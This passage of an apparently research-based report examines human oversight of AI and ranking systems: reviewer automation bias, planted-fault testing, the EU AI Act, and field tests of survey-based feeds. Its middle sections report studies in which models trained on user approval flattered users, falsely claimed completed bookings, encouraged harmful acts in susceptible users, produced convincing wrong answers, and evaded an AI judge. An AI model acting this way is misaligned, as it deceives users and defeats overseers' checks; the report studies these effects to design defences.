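There is evidence for some of these steps. Developers in Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews described such shortcuts, and decades of automation research support the claim that people monitor reliable machines less closely. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent.

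The claim that overseeing agents itself destroys the ability to oversee them comes from a self-described position paper. Testing it would mean following a group of overseers for months and comparing how many faults they caught at the start and at the end. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers only a weak hint. Frequent users of agents caught about as many faults as others did, so their ability had not clearly declined or improved.

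Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it runs. They also expect agents to change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests some adaptation, but nobody knows whether they do so at the right moments.

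### Remedies and the support for them

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the system's, which prevents anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues recommend related methods, tested in experiments, that make people think before they accept AI advice, but they note early evidence that users may dislike systems designed this way. Comparing a reviewer's first and final answers also shows whether the system's advice makes her more accurate. Suppose her first answers are right in 80 of 100 test cases. If she then corrects 6 mistakes but abandons 10 right answers after seeing the system's view, she ends with 76, and the team should stop showing her that view. Answering first takes too long for every routine action, so it suits releases and serious cases.

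De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice. Giving reviewers fewer decisions leaves them more time for each one. A reviewer with 200 approvals to make in 400 minutes has two minutes for each. If automatic checks safely handle 170 of them, she has more than 13 minutes for each of the remaining 30. The team still has to review a sample of the cases that the checks approved. Breaks and limits on shift length are sensible for the same reason, but teams need to test locally to find the right length.

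Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving reviewers between tasks, including between work with and without AI help, which addresses both boredom and loss of skill. The Allegheny workers had learned to make decisions unaided, so their experience is consistent with this suggestion, but it isn't a test of rotation. Moving people too often could prevent them from becoming experts in anything.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others. Asking reviewers for a written reason can create accountability, particularly if a colleague will read it. A form that accepts "looks fine" adds work without making reviewers think, so it is better to ask what evidence would have changed their decision. Teams should keep such questions for important decisions, because answering them 200 times a day would cause the fatigue they are meant to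 prevent.

Incentives can undo all of these remedies. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many cases she clears has a reason to approve quickly, however good the procedure is. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve.

### Measuring the hit rate with planted faults

A team can test reviewers by adding cases with known faults to their normal work and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call these cases canaries. Reviewers should know that the team plants faults, but not which cases contain them. The team must make sure that no planted fault reaches real users.

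Suppose a team plants 50 faults and reviewers catch 30. The estimated hit rate is 30/50, or 60%. For a hit rate *h* measured on *n* faults, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*) / *n*)

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 percentage points, so the true hit rate is probably between 46% and 74%. This makes the sample sizes in the previous section uncertain too. A team needed 498 cases at a hit rate of 60%, but would need 650 at 46% and 404 at 74%.

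With only 50 planted faults in each test, a team can detect large changes but not small ones. If reviewers caught 25 in the next test, the fall could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 20 would probably reflect a real decline in how well they catch faults. Planting 200 faults would halve the margin of error to about 7 points.

The team should also include sound cases, because someone who rejects 60% of cases at random will catch about 60% of the planted faults. Reviewers who catch 30 of 50 faults and wrongly reject only 5 of 50 sound cases can clearly tell faulty cases from sound ones.

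A single hit rate can mislead if some faults are much harder to spot than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of silent faults that people resolved ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. A team that planted only the easier kind would overrate its reviewers. It should base planted faults on real ones, especially those that earlier reviews missed, and report the results for each kind. The 50 faults should also differ from one another, because the margin above assumes independent results.

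Planted faults may also improve attention, since a visible failure seemed to make people more careful in the next task. But the same effect can make the test overestimate how well reviewers catch real faults. If one case in ten contains a planted fault, reviewers may look harder than they would if real faults appeared once in a thousand cases. Keeping planted faults rare makes the estimate more realistic, but it takes longer to collect 50 results.

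Goodhart's law also applies to reviewers' hit rates. If managers reward a high hit rate, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted cases look like instead of looking for real faults. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. The team should agree in advance that a low hit rate leads first to a lighter workload, a break or more training. It should also show reviewers what they missed, since performance in the coding experiment improved after feedback.

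Planted faults cannot reveal problems that nobody on the team recognises as faults. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), a report from a Dutch research programme, describes a discussion of two real decision systems in health and welfare. Participants concluded that both systems were built on biased intuitions that their human overseers shared, so the overseers were badly placed to notice unfairness. People affected by a system should therefore also help choose the faults.

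### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and remain alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene in the system's operation. Organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

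The EU has postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 requires developers to plan for automation bias, which goes further than requiring a human to approve each decision. But it sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't require planted faults. A lender could give a trained employee the authority to overrule its credit model and still not know whether she would notice a wrongful refusal. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would need evidence on that point before it could use such a model.

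## Keeping the system from shaping the judgements it is scored on

Even a rested, well-trained reviewer can be influenced by the system she judges. Once people's approval is the score, a system can raise it by serving them better, but also by changing what they approve of. Nobody has to intend this, because training reinforces whatever earned approval, however it was earned. The influence can take three forms:

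- **Pleasing the rater:** the system flatters people or agrees with them, and they reward it for that.
- **Seeming right when wrong:** people want a correct answer, but the system gets better at producing wrong answers that look correct.
- **Shifting the rater's preferences:** over time, the system changes what people want into something it can supply more easily.

Telling a rater the facts may be enough to change her rating if she approved a wrong answer, but probably not if her preferences have changed.

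### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice. One set of requests was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models, on average, told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

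In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a flattering version and others to one that didn't flatter. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers couldn't know who was at fault in each conflict, so some people may have been right to feel surer. But a rating collected at the end of the chat would reward flattery either way.

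Cheng and colleagues published the final version of the study in Science in March 2026. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for weeks. Flattering AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but they became less satisfied with their real-world interactions over time. When offered a choice of chatbots, most picked the flattering one because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. Letting users choose their own chatbot therefore doesn't solve the problem.

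*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic by default. About a third of these failures were severe. Standing instructions to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight then became significantly more likely to be cold to people who needed support. About half of these new failures were severe, and a team that measured only sycophancy would have missed them.

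### Training on user feedback

The experiments on how training produces such behaviour date mostly from 2024 and used small models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. In another, they asked an assistant to book a ticket when the booking tool was broken.

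When users rewarded such replies, the therapist learned to encourage the harmful behaviour, and the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. The researchers then changed the therapist's users so that only some would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

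A simple calculation shows why having only a few susceptible users is no protection. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. Ordinary users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while for susceptible users the rates are 20% and 90%.

| What the model does | Approvals from 980 ordinary users | Approvals from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
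| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Encouraging everyone would lower the score sharply, but treating the two groups differently gives the highest total. It raises the overall approval rate from 78.8% to 80.2%, which a product team would probably welcome.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. The benchmark questions may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour when trained on such feedback.

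No real people took part, so these experiments show what the incentive can produce, not how often it does so in commercial products. Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated ratings need to be realistic for only a small minority of users. That seems reasonable for the therapist, since GPT-4o also became sycophantic after OpenAI added user ratings to the model's reward in an update.

### Wrong answers that look right

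In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models based on human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people who checked programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

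Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

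The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the questions, with the reward model built for the task, the share of people's judgements that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

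A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When the critics fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

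In a response printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that many companies also have to shorten their training texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long documents. This is a fair description of hurried rating, but it limits what the study shows. The study is good evidence that training can make errors harder to spot when the reward comes from a judge who can't check the facts, but weak evidence that this also happens when the judge can check them.

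Carroll also co-authored the user-feedback study, and the critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Coding agents may create a similar incentive. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat a tired overseer's quick approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next review even more superficial. They suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer tires. The argument is plausible, but they have not measured such a cycle.

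### Satisfied users with poorer judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm to users' judgement in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Software classified 1.5 million conversations by whether they could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and even the most common, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

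The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some also contained signs that the harm had happened. In those conversations, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. But users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it, gave much lower ratings.

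The study shows that a high rating is no evidence that a reply is free of the harmful element. It doesn't prove that people preferred that element, because people who rate a chatbot are not typical users, nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply to the same request, and the classifier makes mistakes.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial requests that invited a harmful reply, such as a demand for a verdict on someone's partner. They generated 32 replies to each and used a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select among them. Stronger selection barely changed the share of harmful replies. Users appeared to prefer such replies; the reward model did not favour them, but it did not reliably filter them out either.

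### Which preferences should count

All of this assumes that people have a settled view that the system distorts. The problem is harder when the system changes what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, formalises this problem. Usually, a reward function R gives one value to each step from a state s to a new state s′ by an action a. Carroll and colleagues make that value depend on the person's current preferences, θ, and write it as R_θ(s, a, s′). The system's actions can change θ, so the same step can be good by a person's earlier preferences and bad by her later ones.

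Suppose a feed could either leave a reader's interests as they are or develop a new interest in her over a year. She then rates the feed out of 10.

| | By her preferences now | By her preferences after that year |
|---|---|---|
| Interests left alone | 6 | 6 |
| New interest built up | 3 | 9 |

If her earlier preferences count, the feed should not change her, and if her later ones count, it should. If the new interest is gambling, most people would go by her earlier preferences. If it is chess, most would go by her later ones, because she has learned to enjoy something worthwhile. The ratings are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the ratings can treat gambling and chess differently.

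A third possibility is to count the preferences she would have if she were fully informed, meaning that she knew what each year would be like and how the feed would bring about the change. This standard gives her a reason to reject manipulation even if she would enjoy the result. But nobody can observe what a fully informed person would want. Explaining the options to her may itself influence her, and a system that supplies the explanation can steer her answer.

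Forbidding all influence doesn't work, because a useful answer often changes what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A designer therefore has to decide which changes are acceptable. One reasonable rule is to let people ask for a change in advance ("introduce me to new music") and to review any other large shift in their tastes, even if they now give higher ratings.

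There is less evidence for gradual shifts than for the other two forms of influence. The nearest experimental result comes from another of Williams and colleagues' settings, where simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but this was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training over one or two steps.

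### Defences and their limits

Having people other than the users rate a model's answers gives some protection, because the model usually has no information about these raters and can't adapt to their individual weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as trust in confident prose, and outside raters did approve wrong answers in a study by Wen and colleagues. The protection also shrinks if raters talk to the model themselves, because their messages give it information about them. Outside raters may also miss what matters to a particular user, so their ratings should supplement users' judgements rather than replace them.

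**Delayed ratings.** A user who is falsely told that her plane ticket is booked may give a thumbs-up at once and a thumbs-down at the airport. Asking her a week later would catch the lie. The low ratings from people who regretted their actions also suggest that waiting can help. But waiting helps only when people discover the problem, and most users whom Claude had confirmed in a false belief showed no sign of doubting it. Waiting also slows feedback, and people who were badly served may leave before they are asked. If the system is changing someone's preferences, a delay gives it longer to do so.

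**Ratings after the facts are known.** Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is the best-supported defence where somebody can establish the facts, but it takes a lot of work. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, and each program had an average of 34 tests. Many personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no such answer. Raters who know how things turned out may also mark down good advice that happened to end badly, so they should also see what could have been known when the advice was given.

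**Caps on the weight of user feedback.** A cap works only if the rest of the score opposes the harmful behaviour. Suppose the score is

(1 − w) × outside rating + w × user rating

where w is the weight on users. As in the earlier example, a susceptible user's average rating is 0.2 for sound advice and 0.9 for harmful encouragement. If outside raters give these 0.8 and 0.1, encouragement wins only when w is above one half. But if the encouragement is so subtle that outside raters give it 0.75, it wins once w is above about 7%. A cap of 20% would stop the obvious version and favour the subtle one.

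Williams and colleagues tested something similar by mixing general safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. This may be because the examples came from other kinds of conversation and did little to discourage the harmful replies. The mixture did improve benchmark scores, which could make a team think it had solved the problem.

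### The held-out panel

Mitchell and colleagues say that approval can be part of oversight only if somebody audits it against independent measures. A held-out panel can provide such a measure, because its judgements never train or tune the system. If users' approval rises from 70% to 78% while the panel's approval falls from 68% to 63%, the team has reason to suspect that the system is shaping its users' judgements.

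If 2% of users are susceptible and the panel reads a random sample of 100 conversations, about two will come from those users, too few to affect the average. The panel should therefore also read a sample of long, personal conversations that users rated highly, with the users' consent and identifying details removed. Some panel members should not use the product at all, since regular use may shift members' standards too.

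The panel loses its value if its scores begin to influence the system. One reason is chance. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions and releases the one with the highest panel score. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the released version's score will be, on average, about 4.6 points above its true quality. The team would report an improvement, but a new panel would, on average, find none.

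The other reason is that training adapts to whatever the panel fails to notice. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing this when they used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the judge let this through. The filter was still worth having because it reduced harm in several settings. But the judge's approval was no longer evidence that the model was honest, because training had selected for replies the judge would approve. Human panel members would notice different things, but they would miss things too.

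A panel with no influence on the system would be external input. A panel can have a fixed effect, such as blocking a release after a poor result, without supplying training data, but even this steers the system a little. If a faulty version has a 20% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits it to five independent panels has a 67% chance of getting it through. The designers should therefore limit resubmissions and require teams to explain what has changed.

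When the panel finds a fault, it can describe the problem in general terms, and the team can collect new judgements from other raters to fix it. The panel's scores and test cases stay out of training. If the team needs to train on them, it should recruit a new panel with new cases before it checks the system again.

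## Testing whether the loop corrects drift

A team can detect drift with a held-out panel, but it can't tell whether the human component is helping without knowing how far the system would have drifted otherwise. It therefore has to run the system with and without human judgements and compare the results. It also needs a version with useless judgements, for the same reason that a drug trial needs a placebo.

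### Three versions of one system

For a feed that ranks posts by clicks and survey answers, the three versions would be:

| Version | What the optimiser uses |
|---|---|
| Proxy only | Clicks |
| Judged | Clicks, plus each survey answer matched to the post the person judged |
| Shuffled | Clicks, plus the same survey answers dealt out at random among the posts |

The shuffled version controls for the side effects of adding judgements, which also adds a term to the ranking score, reduces the relative weight of clicks and makes the engineers retrain the model. Any of these could change what the panel thinks of the feed, even if the judgements were worthless. The shuffled version has the same extra term, number of answers and share of positive answers, but the answers carry no information about the posts they are attached to. If the judged version does better than the shuffled one, the likely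 reason is what people said about particular posts.

The team starts all three versions from the same system, assigns users to them at random and retrains each one the same number of times. Panel members then judge a random sample of outputs from each version without knowing which version produced them. The team does not use their answers for training, for the reasons given in the previous section.

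Shuffling the judgements can be dangerous. If some are warnings about harmful medical advice, the shuffled version might promote that advice and bury something harmless. The team should keep its hard limits in force in all three versions. If that isn't enough, it can run the shuffled version on stored requests and show the outputs only to the panel.

A gate needs a different dummy because it has no ratings to shuffle. The team could compare a gate where reviewers choose which releases to hold back with one that holds back the same number at random. If both do equally well, any benefit comes from releasing less often, not from the reviewers' judgement.

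### Reading the result

Suppose the feed runs for three months with these invented results:

| Version | Change in clicks | Change in panel approval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | +8% | −3 points |
| Judged | +5% | +1 point |
| Shuffled | +8% | −3 points |

The proxy-only version overoptimised, since clicks rose while the panel's approval fell. The judged version finished 4 points higher in approval, but its clicks grew by 3 percentage points less. The shuffled version did no better than clicks alone, so merely adding a term to the formula doesn't explain the gain. We would expect this because a model that learns from random answers predicts roughly the same value for every post, and adding the same number to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

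If the shuffled version had also ended at +5% and +1 point, the team would have to conclude that the whole benefit came from reducing the influence of clicks. It could then get the same benefit without asking people any questions.

The shuffled version doesn't rule out the possibility that the judged version did less damage because it optimised less. The judged version raised clicks by only 5%, and an optimiser that goes less far usually does less damage. The team should therefore have the panel also judge the saved copy of the proxy-only version from the week when its clicks had risen by 5%. If approval had fallen by 1 point by then, the judged version's advantage at the same level of clicks is 2 points rather than 4, and stopping the proxy-only version early would have achieved the other 2 points.

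The test also uses the panel's approval as the intended outcome, although readers can miss slow harm and harm to outsiders. It misses some effects on the people who post, too, because they write for users of all three versions at once. If the feed rewards angry posts and they write more of them, all three versions get worse together. Assigning whole communities to each version would catch some of this, but the team would then have far fewer units to compare.

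### How many answers the panel has to give

Small differences in approval are expensive to detect. If panel members answer yes or no, the number of answers needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, and *d* is the difference between them. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two versions were equally good, the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true difference is *d*, the test will detect it 80% of the time. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and it is largest when the approval rates are around 50%.

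For a difference of 2 points around 50%, this gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0004, or 9,800 answers per version.

| Difference to detect | Answers per version |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 4 points | 2,450 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. In the invented example, 2,450 answers per version would be enough to detect the judged version's 4-point advantage, but not to establish its 1-point rise since the start. The team could therefore say that judgements prevented a decline, but not that the feed had improved.

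The formula assumes independent answers. If each panel member judges 20 outputs from one version, and two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers, or about 28,400 per version to detect a 2-point difference. Having every member judge outputs from all three versions avoids much of this increase, because a strict judge then lowers all three scores equally.

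Companies with very large numbers of users have the same difficulty. An internal Facebook document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues calls measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Platform staff at their workshop said that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A team would need nearly 6,300 people per version to detect an effect of exactly 0.05.

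### How long to run it

The length of a test matters as much as its size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments on these platforms typically last between three days and three months. Most participants thought that short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. For example, in 95% of 200 experiments compared at Netflix, the decision to launch would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

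Changes to signals of content quality are one of the exceptions, and a survey-based score is often meant to be such a signal. Facebook once switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking formula, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

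A team that looked only at the early results would have dropped the quality terms in both cases. Activity eventually improved, but it is still a proxy metric, so these cases don't show whether users were better off. They show only that a metric's early and later results can conflict. Participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate how common such reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

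Even an effect that keeps its direction can take a while to appear. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use reaches half its eventual size after about a month, according to Sigerson and colleagues. If it approaches that size along a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test measures just over a quarter of the effect and a three-month test about seven-eighths. Three months is therefore a reasonable minimum for the three-version test. A small group of users could stay on each version for a year or more, with the panel judging fresh samples every few months.

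### Surveys in ranking

None of the published field tests of survey-based ranking described here used all three versions, and most measured the wrong thing for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 paper that surveys about individual posts can increase retention (how many users keep coming back). In the body of the paper, they report that several platforms found a correlation between at least one of their survey models and long-term retention, but that not all surveys showed one, and that they knew of no "clear public evidence on this point". The claim therefore rests on what company staff said at a one-day workshop. Retention also measures what the company wants, and people return to things they regret using.

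Two Facebook experiments in the same paper test more directly whether the loop corrects drift. In one, which ran for 15 days in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "was this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Reducing misinformation is only part of the intended outcome, but views of misinformation are a different measure from the survey used in the ranking, so the result isn't circular.

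In the other experiment, Facebook trained a model on negative feedback, such as clicks on the X that hides a post, and used it in ranking. More users then said that posts were worth their time (up 3.3%) or helped them understand political issues (up 3.9%), and inflammatory viral content became 8–10% less common. This is a good design because it evaluated the system with a different kind of human judgement from the one used to train it. The source is a leaked company document, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how long the test ran.

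Meta reports larger effects for the Reels interest survey described earlier. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The announcement doesn't give the test's duration or identify the survey that produced the ratings. If it was the same interest survey, the model was evaluated on the kind of answers it was trained to predict, so higher ratings would show that it works as designed but not that users are better off.

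*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, final version 2026) gives a more detailed account from the same company. All of the researchers worked at Meta. They asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding a person's answer to a model that predicted whether they would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to "was this video worth your time?" didn't improve the predictions.

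They then built a model of the answers, used it to promote some videos and demote others, and tested the result for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |
| Likes | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Skipped videos | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |

The paper calls these figures percentage changes in one place and percentage points in another. If they are percentage changes, users who would have made 10,000 visits made 10,003. The fall in reports and "not interested" clicks is more persuasive because these are a kind of complaint, but they are still behaviour, and nobody asked the users in the test whether the new feed was better.

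Choosing a survey question because it predicts return visits has the same drawback as tuning the survey's weight to increase them. A company that chose this way would drop "was this worth your time?", although that question is much closer to what a reader would want the feed to achieve. Bakhshi and colleagues seem to have become more cautious. In their 2025 preprint, they presented the problem as capturing long-term satisfaction and retention. In the published version, they write about future return to the platform instead, and accept that a two-week test can't establish longer-run value to users.

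Pinterest also uses human judgements in ranking. MediaPost reports that these signals come from in-app surveys and independent assessments of content quality, and that the company warns against relying on them too heavily. Their adoption suggests that a large platform finds them useful, but it doesn't show whether they correct drift. Leif Sigerson, one of the two Pinterest employees MediaPost quotes, also co-wrote both workshop papers, so the article and the papers are not fully independent sources.

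### Asking Twitter users what they want

Researchers outside the companies can't usually change a ranking system, but they can ask people about its output. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in the United States over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

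Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. So the proxy metric and users' own judgements roughly agreed across all tweets but conflicted on political ones. A designer with a limited survey budget could start by asking users about political posts.

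Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that used people's answers, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. Selecting tweets this way guaranteed good ratings, so the feed's other effects are more informative. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking readers what they want can therefore reduce hostility while making a feed more one-sided, which is a reason to include people from both sides when judging the result.

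The study measured something close to the intended outcome, and no platform controlled it. But it captured only single moments, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Nobody used the simulated feed, so we don't know whether people would have been happy with it after a month.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

Buttons such as "not interested" let any user object at any time, whereas surveys ask only a few users at random. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), preferences expressed through such controls are the most robust guide to long-term value where they exist, but only a fraction of users adopt them. Most platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that a few per cent of users do so, not counting those who follow accounts. Use also depends heavily on default settings. According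 to one internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube acts on such objections. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly determined what each person's button did. For some people, it sent YouTube a dislike or another of the site's own feedback signals. For others, it was a placebo that did nothing. The analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

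The outcome was how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to a rejected one. Mozilla gives these shares of bad recommendations prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Users' judgement had a real but weak effect on the system. Even the most effective signal let through 57 of every 100 unwanted recommendations, and the "not interested" button let through 89. In Mozilla's survey of 2,757 participants, many described controlling their recommendations by trial and error, with limited success.

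The placebo button makes this the closest of the field studies to the three-version test. People who press such a button may differ from those who don't, and may change what they watch afterwards. Since the placebo group also pressed a button, neither explains the difference between groups. Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for users to have more control, but random assignment leaves less room for that interest to affect the result.

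Twenty-four research assistants classified 44,434 pairs of videos by similarity, and a model trained on their work estimated the rest of about 163 million. But similarity to a rejected video is still a proxy for an unwanted recommendation. Someone who rejects one cookery video may want others, and Mozilla accepts that one click shouldn't necessarily suppress a whole topic. What people watched later may also have given YouTube a good reason to bring the topic back. So the percentages measure how much weight YouTube gave to an objection, and only indirectly how much the recommendations improved.

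### Facebook's repair

A team can also try to correct drift by choosing a better proxy. In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", a metric that gave more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments and shares, than to passive viewing. Facebook tested the change against groups of users who kept the old ranking, and Cunningham and colleagues collect the results from leaked documents. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Other measures of satisfaction and relevance showed little or no significant change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months.

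Unlike most of the others, these tests used people's own reports of their experience. The results suggest that the repair did little to improve what people reported, although even large ranking changes rarely affect such broad measures.

Critics usually say that the metric drifted too, because arguments also produce comments and shares. The evidence in Cunningham and colleagues' paper fits this account. Platform staff reported that heavily shared posts tend to be of lower quality, especially on politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, which suggests that it no longer trusted them as a sign of value. But this later change doesn't show how quickly the gap between the metric and value grew, or how much of it the metric caused. Comments and shares, like clicks, are behaviour rather than judgements people were asked to give,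 so the case is a warning about replacing one behavioural metric with another, and is weaker evidence about building in people's considered answers.

The field tests differ in who ran them, how long they lasted and what they measured:

| Test | Run by | Length | Outcome measured |
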